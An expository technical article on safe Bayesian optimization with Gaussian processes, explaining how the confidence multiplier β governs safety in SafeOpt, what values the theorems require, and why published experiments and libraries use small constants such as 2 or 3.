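# Constant confidence multipliers in safe Bayesian optimization, and the values that theory requires

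## How a safe learning algorithm uses a confidence multiplier

Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of a machine, process or medical treatment when every trial takes time or money. After each trial, a statistical model predicts how untried settings would perform and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and the algorithm uses both to choose the next trial. Safe Bayesian optimization also requires that no setting it tries perform worse than a fixed limit. The algorithm therefore tries a new setting only if a pessimistic estimate, the prediction minus β times the uncertainty, is above the limit. The factor β is called the confidence multiplier. The safety theorems require a β that depends on the unknown function, the noise and the data, and that generally grows as data accumulate, but most implementations fix it at a small round number such as 2 or 3.

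### The task

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) stated the problem in the form that most later work has kept. An unknown function f gives the true value of each input, or setting, in a finite set D. In round t the algorithm picks an input xₜ and receives a noisy measurement yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ. It looks for an input with a high value, subject to f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round, where h is the safety threshold. Evaluating an input whose true value is below h is a safety violation. Because f is unknown, the user has to supply a seed set S₀ of safe inputs to start from.

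In one test case, Sui and colleagues applied their algorithm to spinal cord therapy, where an electrode array over the spinal cord stimulates the leg muscles. The array can be configured in many ways, some of which help rehabilitation while others are painful. They used recordings of 351 stimulations in 126 configurations from rats with spinal cord injuries, and the algorithm's goal was to maximize muscle activity.

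Controller tuning has since become a common use of the algorithm. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) was the first paper to use it for this purpose. A longer follow-up, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), describes a typical run. The input is a pair of controller gains, and each trial is a five-second flight in which the quadrotor must move one metre. The search region includes gains that would certainly crash the quadrotor. The starting gains fly it badly but keep it stable.

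Constrained Bayesian optimization is a similar but much more lenient problem. As Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, it requires only the final answer to satisfy the constraints, whereas safe Bayesian optimization requires every sample to satisfy them.

### Predicting an unknown function from a few trials

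The statistical model is nearly always a Gaussian process (GP), which treats the values of f at different inputs as jointly normal random variables. GP regression starts from a prior guess, usually zero everywhere, and revises it with the measurements. After t trials it returns a posterior mean μ and a posterior standard deviation σ at every input x:

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ(x)² = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

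Here the kernel k specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are assumed to be related. The vector kₜ(x) holds the kernel values between x and the inputs already tried, the matrix Kₜ holds the kernel values among those inputs, yₜ lists the measurements, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ is the nominal noise variance, which the user sets and which may differ from the true variance.

As an example, suppose that k(x, x) = 1 everywhere, λ = 0.01, and one trial returned y = 1. At an input whose kernel value with the tried input is 0.9, the mean is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.44. At an input whose kernel value is only 0.1, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is almost 1, its value before any trial. The prediction is therefore less uncertain near the data and returns to the prior far from it.

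The measurements yₜ appear in the formula for μ but not in the formula for σ. With a fixed kernel, σ depends only on where the trials took place. Surprising results therefore do not change σ, even though they might suggest that f is much rougher than the kernel implies.

Most of the assumptions are in the kernel. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a lengthscale of 0.05, meaning they believed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 can alter performance a great deal. They also chose a prior standard deviation, which sets the expected size of the function values. They fixed both before the first flight. Many users of Bayesian optimization re-estimate such parameters as data arrive, but the confidence intervals may then fail to contain the true function, and Berkenkamp and colleagues relied on those intervals for safety.

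### From a standard deviation to an interval

The algorithm combines μ(x) and σ(x) into an interval μ(x) ± βσ(x). Several papers write the multiplier as √β, but in this report β denotes the whole multiplier. If f were a random draw from the GP and the noise were normal with variance λ, an interval with β = 2 would contain f(x) with a probability of about 95 percent for a single input in a single round.

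A safety guarantee needs more than this, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. The function f is fixed, and the only randomness comes from the data. The intervals must also contain the function's value at every input and in every round at once, which this report calls uniform coverage. This must happen with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses the failure probability δ. Since f is no longer a random draw, an assumption about f itself has to replace the prior distribution, usually a bound on its RKHS norm.

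A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the collection of functions that one can build from a given kernel. Its basic members are weighted sums of kernel functions, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with the norm ‖f‖ given by ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The norm measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. For example, if f drops from +1 to −1 between two inputs, again with k(x, x) = 1, and the kernel value between them is 0.5, the norm must be at least 2. If the kernel value is 0.98, so that the two inputs are nearly interchangeable under the kernel, the norm must be at least 10. The norm bound B is the upper limit on ‖f‖ that the user assumes.

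The monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that, when there is no noise, σ(x) equals the largest prediction error at x over all functions of norm 1. This largest error grows in proportion to the function's norm, so |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ σ(x). Without noise, a multiplier equal to B is therefore always enough, and a multiplier of 2 has this guarantee only for functions whose norm is at most 2.

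Noise adds a further term, which involves the noise constant R and which the next section derives from the theorems. Noise ε is sub-Gaussian with constant R if, given everything that happened before, the expected value of exp(νε) is at most exp(R²ν²/2) for every real number ν. Informally, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. R describes the measurement process, while λ is a setting in the regression formula, so changing λ does not change the noise.

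### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, starts with the seed set and repeats the same round until the user stops it or the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

1. **Intervals.** The algorithm computes μ ± βσ at every input from the data so far. The original version intersects this interval with all earlier ones, so that the lower bound ℓₜ(x) can only rise and the upper bound uₜ(x) can only fall.
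2. **Safe set.** Starting from the inputs that already count as safe, it adds every x′ for which some safe x satisfies ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two inputs and L is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance.
3. **Expanders.** Within the safe set it marks each input x that might enlarge the set. The test is optimistic: if the value at x turned out to be as high as uₜ(x), would at least one input outside the set qualify?
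4. **Maximizers.** It also marks each safe input whose upper bound reaches the highest lower bound in the safe set, since any of these could still be the best one.
5. **Choice.** Among all the marked inputs it picks the one with the widest interval.
6. **Update.** It evaluates that input on the real system and adds the measurement to the data.

At the end, the algorithm returns the safe input with the highest lower bound. This may not be the best input overall, because better inputs may lie beyond a band of unsafe inputs that no safe sequence of trials can cross.

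Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule without expanders, which always picks the input with the highest upper bound inside the safe set. They ran both on 100 random functions, with 100 random safe starting points each. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because nothing in it favored mediocre inputs at the edge of the safe set, where sampling would have expanded the set.

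The second step exists in another version that many robotics applications use. It drops the Lipschitz constant and reads the safe set directly from the lower bounds:

Sₜ = S₀ ∪ {x : μₜ₋₁(x) − βσₜ₋₁(x) ≥ h}

Sui and colleagues had mentioned the possibility of working without the Lipschitz constant L, and Berkenkamp and colleagues did so in their 2015 paper because L was one more number to tune. A wrong L makes the algorithm either too cautious or unsafe. To find expanders without L, they add an artificial, noise-free data point at a candidate's upper bound, recompute the lower bounds elsewhere and count how many new inputs would then count as safe. The theory for this version is weaker because it is hard to prove that the algorithm explores everything it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues keep L because they think an algorithm should use such knowledge where it exists.

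The choice of version also affects how heavily safety depends on β. The version with a Lipschitz constant L needs correct lower bounds only at inputs already in the safe set, and it uses L to bound how much the function can change between those inputs and new ones. The direct version needs a correct interval at the new input itself, where there are no data yet and the prediction depends on the kernel.

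### Why safety comes down to the intervals

If uniform coverage holds, every input that the direct version adds to the safe set satisfies f(x) ≥ μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h. The seeds are safe by assumption, so the whole set is safe. The Lipschitz version needs one more step, which holds if the Lipschitz constant L is correct: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. The algorithm evaluates only inputs in the safe set, so it never violates the safety constraint.

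Safety depends on whether the lower bounds hold, and for a given kernel, λ and data set, only β changes them. Upper bounds do not affect safety, since one that is too low can only make the algorithm overlook something good. The later steps of the round do not affect it either, so replacing the expanders, the maximizers and the widest-interval rule with a random draw from the safe set would leave the procedure just as safe, though far slower. The safety proof that Berkenkamp and colleagues gave for the direct version in 2016 accordingly takes a few lines, nearly all of them citations of the lemma on valid intervals.

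With the same data and model, the choice of β can determine whether an input enters the safe set. Suppose an untried input has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.3, the threshold is h = 0, and the algorithm uses the direct version. With β = 2, the lower bound is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the input enters the safe set. With β = 4.5, the lower bound is 1.0 − 1.35 = −0.35, so the input stays out. The decision changes at β = (μ − h)/σ, which is about 3.3. If the true value is −0.2, four standard deviations below the mean, the algorithm with β = 2 may evaluate an unsafe setting that β = 4.5 would correctly exclude. If the true value is 0.9, β = 4.5 excludes a safe setting.

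### The cost of a multiplier that is too large

Choosing a very large β can make the confidence bounds overly conservative. Sui and colleagues warned that such bounds slow the algorithm considerably, and Fiedler and colleagues add that they can prevent exploration altogether.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Take one seed input with a true value of 1, a threshold of 0, and the squared exponential kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the inputs and l is the lengthscale. Let the algorithm repeat the seed so often that its value is known exactly. In the direct version, a neighbour at distance d then passes the safety test only if d is at most l·√ln(1 + 1/β²). The safe set can reach this far from the seed:

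| Multiplier β | Reach, in lengthscales |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

SafeOpt works on a finite grid of inputs. If the nearest grid point is 0.15 lengthscales from the seed, an algorithm with β = 10 can never add it to the safe set, however many times it tests the seed. The set of expanders ends up empty, and the algorithm keeps repeating the user's original setting, without violating any constraints or optimizing anything. A finer grid would help in this example, but it would require processing many more inputs and taking many more small steps, each of which may require a real flight or stimulation.

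The Lipschitz version does not stall in quite this way, because repeated trials at the seed keep raising the lower bound there, and the algorithm can then use L to expand the safe set. It does need more trials when β is larger. After n repeats, σ at the seed is roughly √(λ/n), so the number of repeats needed to bring βσ below a given margin grows with the square of β. Raising β from 2 to 4.5 multiplies that number by about five, and raising it from 2 to 10 multiplies it by 25.

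The user also cannot find a good compromise by trying several multipliers on the real system. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the setting allows no tuning phase for β. A trial run could reveal that a multiplier is too small only by evaluating an unsafe input. The user therefore has to choose β by some other means before the first trial.

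## The multiplier that the safety theorems require

SafeOpt is only as safe as its intervals, so a safety theorem for it is mostly a theorem about β. For every function f with ‖f‖ ≤ B, the theorem has to supply multipliers β₁, β₂, … such that

P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This formula states uniform coverage. The probability is only over the measurement noise and its effect on the choice of inputs. If someone ran the whole algorithm 1,000 times on the same f, with fresh noise each time and δ = 0.01, about 10 runs could contain an interval that misses f. In the rest, every interval must contain f, at every input and in every round.

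For the original SafeOpt, it is especially important that the confidence intervals hold for all t ≥ 1. The algorithm intersects each interval with all earlier ones, so a lower bound that is too high in round 3 stays too high for the rest of the run. Safety alone requires only the lower bounds to hold, but the proofs for SafeOpt and its relatives use the full statement.

The difficulty is that the algorithm chooses xₜ₊₁ after seeing y₁, …, yₜ. If an algorithm keeps measuring an input while the results look poor and moves on once they look good, its averages will tend to be too high, even though each measurement is unbiased. This would not matter if f were a random draw from the GP, because f(x), given the measurements, would then be normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, however the inputs were chosen. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) use this fact in *Gaussian Process Optimization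 in the Bandit Setting*. It does not apply to a fixed f, so the proof has to deal with the dependence between inputs and noise directly.

### Two sources of error

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, and each measurement is a true value plus noise. The prediction error therefore splits into two parts. Let fₜ be the vector of true values at the inputs tried so far and ε the vector of noise values. Then

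f(x) − μₜ(x) = [ f(x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹fₜ ] − kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ε.

The bracket is the error that would remain if every measurement were exact, because the data don't fully determine f. Its size is at most ‖f‖σₜ(x), and therefore at most Bσₜ(x). This extends the noise-free bound of the previous section to a positive λ. More data shrink σₜ(x), but its multiplier stays at B for the whole run.

The last term is the contribution of noise to the prediction. It is a sum of noise values with weights w = (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹kₜ(x), and the squares of these weights add up to at most σₜ(x)²/λ. If the user had fixed all inputs before the first trial, the weights would be constants, and the sum would have tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation Rσₜ(x)/√λ. A constant multiplier would then be enough for any single input. This argument fails for SafeOpt because it chooses inputs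 based on earlier noisy measurements, which makes the weights depend on the noise.

The proof gets around this by allowing for the worst possible weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|wᵀε| ≤ (σₜ(x)/√λ) · √Nₜ, where Nₜ = εᵀKₜ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ε.

The matrix Kₜ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ turns measurements into fitted values, so Nₜ measures how much of the noise the regression fits as if it were signal. Nₜ is the same for every x, so bounding it once covers all x in D. However, Nₜ grows with the number of independent features of f that the data can resolve.

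A self-normalized inequality then limits Nₜ. The name refers to the fact that it measures the accumulated noise against a matrix built from the same inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t at once,

Nₜ ≤ R² [ ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ].

One proof of the inequality follows the quantity exp( Σ g(xᵢ)εᵢ/R − ½ Σ g(xᵢ)² ) for a fixed function g as trials accumulate. It starts at 1. Because the algorithm chooses xᵢ before the noise εᵢ arrives, the sub-Gaussian assumption implies that no trial raises the expected value of this quantity. Averaging over functions g drawn from a GP with kernel k/λ preserves that property and produces an expression containing only Nₜ and the determinant. A nonnegative process that starts at 1 and never rises in expectation has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Applying this bound to the averaged expression and solving for Nₜ gives the inequality.

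Adding the two parts of the error yields a sufficient multiplier:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Only the determinant changes over time. Its logarithm is a sum over trials, in which trial i contributes a positive amount, ln(1 + σᵢ₋₁(xᵢ)²/λ). With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, the first trial contributes 4.6 and a repeat at the same input contributes 0.7. The multiplier therefore grows fastest when the algorithm explores unfamiliar inputs, as it is designed to do.

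The norm bound B must also be correct from the start. Srinivas and colleagues remark that a user without a known bound can guess one and double it when necessary. That works for their goal of limiting the total reward lost during the search, but safe optimization rules it out, just as it rules out tuning β by trial.

### From about 960 to about 4

The first theorem of this kind was far looser than the derivation above. Srinivas and colleagues proved uniform coverage for noise of limited size with

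β² = 2‖f‖² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ),

where γₜ is the information gain, a worst-case version of the determinant term. As Fiedler and colleagues point out, the original SafeOpt paper relied on this value. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, also built their safety theorem on it, for an algorithm that guides a rover over unknown terrain. (Their formula has 2B in place of 2‖f‖² because their B limits the squared norm.)

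Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, replaced it with

β = B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

This is now the usual choice in the theory of SafeOpt-type algorithms. It allows any sub-Gaussian noise, including normal noise, and requires a nominal noise variance λ of at least 1, which is why no factor 1/√λ appears. An earlier self-normalized inequality covered linear models but depended explicitly on the number of features. Common kernels correspond to infinitely many features, so Chowdhury and Gopalan needed a version that depends on the kernel matrix of the data instead.

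For B = 2, R = 0.5, γ = 5, t = 50 and δ = 0.01, the two formulas give very different results:

| Theorem | Calculation | β |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | √(2·2² + 300·5·ln³(5000)) | about 960 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 2 + 0.5·√(2·(5 + 1 + ln 100)) | about 4.3 |

The comparison slightly favors the newer bound, because the two theorems assume different values of λ, and γ depends on λ. With the older theorem's λ of 0.25 (the square of the noise bound) and γ still at 5, the self-normalized formula with its factor R/√λ gives about 6.4, and the ratio is still about 150.

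Nearly all of that gap comes from the older proof. Srinivas and colleagues tracked the squared error from trial to trial and applied a general inequality for sums of dependent variables. For these numbers, the last step of their proof needs a β² of only about 9,000, or a β of about 95, but they then adopted a simpler expression that is larger by a factor of ten. The self-normalized inequality removes another factor of about twenty.

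This difference determines whether SafeOpt can explore at all. In the earlier example of a seed input whose value is known exactly, the direct version can extend its safe set by 0.23 lengthscales with β = 4.3, but by only 0.001 with β = 960. In 2015, SafeOpt run with the multiplier from its own theorem would have kept evaluating the seed.

The theorists who proved these bounds mostly wanted to know how fast the total loss of reward grows over a long run. Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu (2023) note in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* that the newer bound improved this growth rate by no more than logarithmic factors. A constant of 300 does not affect that rate, but in a safety test on a real machine it multiplies the standard deviation.

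### Information gain

Both formulas contain γₜ, which Srinivas and colleagues define as

γₜ = max ½ ln det(I + K_A/λ),

where the maximum runs over all sets A of t inputs and K_A is the kernel matrix of A. Under the GP model, the quantity being maximized is the mutual information between f and the measurements at A, so γₜ is the most that t trials could reveal about f. Some later papers leave out the factor ½, which doubles γ and changes the constants in the formulas accordingly.

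How fast γ grows depends on the kernel. Srinivas and colleagues derived rates for three common kernels in d dimensions. For the Matérn kernel, whose parameter ν sets the smoothness of its functions, the table gives a slower rate than theirs, without logarithmic factors. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports this rate, which an earlier paper established after the work of Srinivas and colleagues.

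| Kernel | Growth of γ | Growth of the noise part of β, for d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d ln t | √(ln t) |
| Squared exponential | (ln t)^(d+1) | (ln t)^1.5 |
| Matérn with ν = 5/2 | t^(d/(5+d)) | t^(1/7) |

These rates are modest. For the Matérn kernel, a hundredfold increase in the number of trials roughly doubles the noise part of β. Rougher kernels and more input dimensions increase the exponent.

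However, a user cannot calculate γ from these rates, because they leave out the constants. At t = 1,000 and d = 2, the expression is about 330 for the squared exponential kernel and about 7 for the Matérn kernel, although the squared exponential kernel is smoother. Computing γ exactly means searching all sets of t inputs, which is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist.

A greedy procedure can approximate γ. It repeatedly adds the input with the largest σ, and the resulting set attains at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of the maximum information gain. Dividing the set's information gain by 0.63 therefore gives an upper bound on γ. The user can run the procedure before the first trial because σ does not depend on the measured values. The loss in accuracy is tolerable, since overestimating γ = 5 by the largest possible factor raises β from 4.3 to 4.6. But the user has to scan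 the whole input set once per trial, which Srinivas and colleagues call laborious.

The definition also makes γ conservative, however accurately it is computed, because the maximum covers sets of inputs spread over the entire domain, while SafeOpt spends its early trials in a small neighbourhood of the seed. Fiedler and colleagues give this conservatism and the difficulty of working with γ as reasons to use the determinant of the actual data instead.

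### Whether the multiplier has to grow

A growing β might be a defect of the proofs, as the factor of 300 was. The case for suspecting this comes from experiments in which the user fixes all inputs in advance. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, restate the bound for that setting: at any single input,

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( 2 ln(2/δ) )

is enough, however many trials there have been. In the running example with λ = 1, that is 3.6. To cover all inputs at once, it suffices for typical kernels to replace γ under the square root by a term of order d ln t, where d is the number of input dimensions.

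For short runs the difference hardly matters. With a grid of 1,000 inputs and a run of 50 rounds, a user who fixed all inputs in advance could divide δ equally among the 50,000 combinations of input and round, which gives β = 4.8. The adaptive bound is smaller, at 4.3, but it becomes the larger of the two once γ exceeds about 10. At γ = 100 the adaptive bound is 9.3, while dividing δ over even 5,000 rounds gives only 5.2.

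Vakili and colleagues formally asked how slowly β can grow when an algorithm may choose its inputs based on earlier results. They expected that the factor √γ could be replaced by one that depends only on the dimension and the logarithm of t, partly because several more complicated algorithms already achieved the better rates of reward loss that such a bound would imply.

Their expectation was wrong in general. Lattimore (2023), in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, proved that the self-normalized bounds cannot be improved in general when measurements arrive continuously in time, and his experiments suggested the same for separate trials. His proof left a gap because it used a domain that expands with the number of samples, and the error it exhibited was not the error at any input in that domain.

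Hu and Simchi-Levi closed that gap. They constructed a kernel on a fixed two-dimensional domain for which, in the worst case over functions, noise and sampling rules, the smallest valid multiplier is of order

B + (R/√λ) · √( γ + ln(1/δ) ).

This matches the known upper bound up to constant factors. For the kernel studied, γ grows like a power of t, so a logarithmic multiplier would eventually fail.

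The construction shows how adaptive sampling can distort the regression. Each input is a pair (a, b), where a lies between −1 and 1 and b is an angle. The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a periodic kernel in b, so the model allows a straight line in a plus a periodic function of b. The true function is f(a, b) = −Ba, which does not depend on b.

The experimenter fixes the values of b before sampling starts, as 20 passes over a ring of equally spaced angles. The values of a are adaptive. The sampling rule uses the true f, so it can subtract f from each measurement and recover the past noise exactly. It then sets the next value of a to a small weighted sum of those noise values. The regression also has to fit a wavy function of b, which absorbs part of the noise. The weights make the remaining variation in a correlate with the remaining noise, so the regression attributes some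 of the noise to a slope in a. Each trial contributes little, but the contributions mostly have the same sign.

Hu and Simchi-Levi then consider the input (1, 0). The values of a in the data are small, so predicting there means extending the fitted slope a long way. With probability at least 6/11, the prediction is too high by a multiple of σ that grows like √γ. Overestimates are the dangerous errors in a safe algorithm, because the lower bound can then lie above the true value. On this example, any multiplier computed from the data must also reach the order of √γ with substantial probability if it is to have valid coverage.

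The result concerns very long runs, because the constants in the proof take effect only after roughly 10¹² samples when the smoothness parameter of the periodic kernel and λ are both 1. Even then, for B = 2 and R = 0.5, the proof shows only that the multiplier must be at least about 0.9. The true requirement may be much higher, and the effect may begin much earlier, but the lower bound cannot show that β = 2 or β = 3 is too small for an experiment with 50 trials.

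The construction needs the linear component to steer its estimated slope, and Hu and Simchi-Levi do not know whether the most popular kernels, Matérn and squared exponential, permit the same inflation on their own.

### SafeOpt's own sampling rule

The upper bounds hold for every sampling rule that does not depend on future noise, and the safety proof for SafeOpt uses nothing more specific about how the algorithm picks its inputs. The lower bound shows that, for some kernels, no theorem covering all such rules can have a multiplier that grows more slowly than √γ. It does not establish how large an error SafeOpt's own choices can produce. A theorem tailored to those choices could allow a smaller multiplier, and Hu and Simchi-Levi explicitly leave open the possibility of analyses specific to particular designs.

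There are reasons to hope for one. SafeOpt has no access to f and cannot recover the noise from its measurements, so it cannot choose its inputs the way the constructed rule does. Its main criterion, picking the input with the widest interval, does not depend on the measurements when β is the same for all inputs and the algorithm uses the current intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones. If it applied that criterion to a fixed set of inputs, the sequence of trials would be known in advance, and the bound without γ would apply.

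The measurements affect where SafeOpt samples through the safe set, the expanders and the maximizers. An input is more likely to join the safe set when noise has raised its lower bound, so the sampling locations depend on past noise in a way that favours optimistic errors. SafeOpt also cannot reduce σ at will, because it may not sample outside the safe set, and the decisions that matter most for safety concern inputs just beyond the set's edge. The worst-case results do not determine how much inflation this milder dependence can cause.

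Other algorithms avoid the problem by changing how they collect data. Vakili and colleagues describe one that works in batches and resets the GP at the start of each batch, so the inputs within a batch do not depend on that batch's noise and the fixed-design bound applies. SafeOpt instead reuses all its data in every round, which makes good use of expensive trials but requires the general bound, which depends on γ.

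## The constants used in practice and the reasons given for them

Experiments rarely use these formulas. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that computed β from a theorem. The implementations they knew of all used heuristics, such as fixing β at 2, 3 or 4.

### Constants in papers and software

In their 2015 quadrotor paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β, the number that defines the desired confidence interval, to 2. The paper contains no formula for β or theorem about it.

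Their 2016 paper does contain a theorem. Its lemma on valid intervals requires

β = B + 4R √( γ + 1 + ln(1/δ) ),

which is about 8.5 for the values used in the previous section (B = 2, R = 0.5, γ = 5, δ = 0.01). Here γ counts the measurements of the performance and of every separate safety constraint, so a task with several constraints needs a larger multiplier. For the quadrotor run in the same paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues nevertheless used 2. They explain that the lemma's value may be impractically conservative in experiments and that a constant is an option in some applications.

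The gap is much wider in the work of Turchetta and colleagues. Their theorem uses the older bound, so it requires a β of about 960 in the same example, but they fixed β at 2 in their experiment. A simulated rover explored a 120 by 70 metre area, built from Mars elevation data, for up to 525 iterations. They chose the constant to show that a less conservative setting than the theorem's could be safe in practice.

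Fiedler and colleagues also list a β of 3 for Helwa and colleagues (2019) and for Baumann and colleagues (2021), and a β of 4 for Sukhija and colleagues (2022). GoSafe, the method of Baumann and colleagues, can switch to a backup controller during a trial, so its safety does not depend on β alone.

The multiplier that Sui and colleagues used in the first SafeOpt experiments is less certain. Fiedler and colleagues note that the 2015 paper does not report its precise settings, but they infer from its descriptions that it used some heuristic. A rough calculation supports this inference. With λ = 0.01 and a seed whose value is 0.5 above the threshold, a β of 960 would require about 37,000 repeated evaluations of the seed before its lower bound reached the threshold. An algorithm with that multiplier could not have explored 100 random functions from 100 starting points each.

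A constant multiplier is the easiest choice in public software because it is the default. The documentation of the Python library SafeOpt gives a default of `beta=2`, while the README of its release 0.14 gives `beta=3.0`. The two signatures also differ in another argument, so they probably describe different versions of the code. A paper that reports only "default settings" therefore leaves its multiplier unclear. SafeOpt also accepts a function of the time step, so a user who had worked out γ for each round could supply a growing multiplier. The safe_learning library has a default of 2.0, described as the scaling factor for the standard deviation.

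| Source | Value as printed | β in the interval μ ± βσ |
|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2015 | β = 2 | 2 |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2016 | √β = 2 | 2 |
| Turchetta and colleagues | β = 2, in an interval with √β | 1.41 or 2 |
| Helwa and colleagues; Baumann and colleagues | 3, according to Fiedler and colleagues | 3 |
| Sukhija and colleagues | 4, according to Fiedler and colleagues | 4 |
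| SafeOpt library, documentation | default of 2 | 2 |
| SafeOpt library, README of release 0.14 | default of 3.0 | 3 |
| safe_learning library | default of 2.0 | 2 |

The early choice of 2 came from the influential first quadrotor paper, which Stenger and colleagues credit with introducing safe Bayesian optimization to control and robotics. Their 2026 review counted 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization of any kind to tune parameters on hardware, so the count does not measure how many users of the safe kind still fix β.

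### Why equal constants can differ

Values of β are not always directly comparable across papers, because some papers multiply the standard deviation by β and others by √β. Srinivas and colleagues wrote the interval as μ ± √β σ, and many later papers kept that form because the theorems are easier to state for the squared multiplier. Berkenkamp and colleagues used β as the multiplier in their first quadrotor paper and √β in their second. They changed the setting from β = 2 to √β = 2, so the multiplier stayed the same.

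Turchetta and colleagues also define the interval with √β, but they report β = 2. If that value is meant literally, their multiplier is √2, or about 1.41. For a normal variable, using 1.41 instead of 2 lowers the coverage from 95 to 84 percent and raises the chance that the lower bound is too high from 2.3 to 7.9 percent.

Turchetta and colleagues may still have used 2 as the multiplier. They set the accuracy at which exploration stops to β times the standard deviation of the noise, which would be the natural formula if β itself were the multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues, who write the interval without a square root, also list the value as 2. The square root also affects the comparison with the theorem, which in the notation of Turchetta and colleagues requires a β of about 927,000 in the running example. That number is directly comparable with their 2 only if the 2 is also a squared multiplier,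 in which case the multipliers are about 960 and 1.41.

The second trap is the kernel's amplitude, the prior standard deviation it assigns to the function values. If one user multiplies both the kernel and λ by 4, the posterior mean stays the same, because the two changes cancel in its formula, but σ doubles everywhere. With β = 2, this user gets exactly the intervals that another user gets from the original kernel and λ with β = 4.

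The β that a theorem requires compensates for such a change. Under the larger kernel, the norm of f and R/√λ are both half as large, while the determinant in the noise term does not change. The required β therefore halves, and the interval βσ stays the same. With a heuristic constant, the interval changes with the choice of scale, even though that choice has no effect on the machine.

In one paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the amplitude, or prior standard deviation, to 5 percent of the initial controller's cost for their first controller and 20 percent for their second. They chose 20 percent because they assumed that tuning could improve the initial controller by about that much. Far from the data, β = 2 subtracts 10 percent of the initial cost from the prediction in the first case and would subtract 40 percent in the second.

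Changing the kernel's amplitude while keeping λ fixed affects σ more at some inputs than at others. At an input with a large number n of repeated trials, σ is close to √(λ/n) and barely changes. At an untried input, σ grows almost in proportion to the amplitude. The amplitude therefore has the most influence at inputs whose safety is still uncertain. Readers can infer little about how cautious an experiment was from "β = 3" unless the paper also reports λ and the kernel's amplitude and lengthscales.

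### The case for a constant

Defenders of a constant multiplier can point out that the theorems are worst-case results. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark in their 2016 paper that their lemma holds even if an adversary chooses the function, as long as its norm is at most B. No adversary chooses a quadrotor's performance function, so a smaller multiplier may well be enough for it.

This is a reason to expect that a constant smaller than the theorem's value will be enough, but it does not justify 2 or any other specific number. The argument is also much weaker now that Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound has lowered the required value in the running example to 4.3. A constant of 4 almost meets that requirement, but only because B is 2 in the example. With B = 10, the same formula gives 12.3.

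The number 2 usually comes from the GP's 95 percent interval, which applies to a single input in a single round. The quadrotor run covered 10,000 combinations of gains and 30 trials, which makes 300,000 lower bounds. If the GP model were exactly right and all of these bounds had to hold with 99 percent probability, dividing the failure probability equally among them would give a β of 5.4. A smaller value would suffice in practice because neighbouring inputs have similar errors, but the search region is 14 lengthscales wide in each direction, so many inputs are almost uncorrelated under the kernel.

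Both groups that used 2 knew this and accepted a weaker aim. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that a constant roughly corresponds to limiting the failure probability per iteration instead of over all iterations. Turchetta and colleagues give the same reason. They wanted the weaker aim because a guarantee for the whole run limits the total failure probability, and each step beyond the inputs already known to be safe uses up part of that limit, which makes the algorithm cautious. The description is accurate, but the owner of a robot still has to accept the risk of the whole run.

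A more practical argument for a constant is that users cannot evaluate the theorem's formula, because they know neither γ nor B. For γ, this is mostly untrue. Immediately before suggesting a constant, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest replacing γ with the information that the data have actually provided, which they say preserves the safety results.

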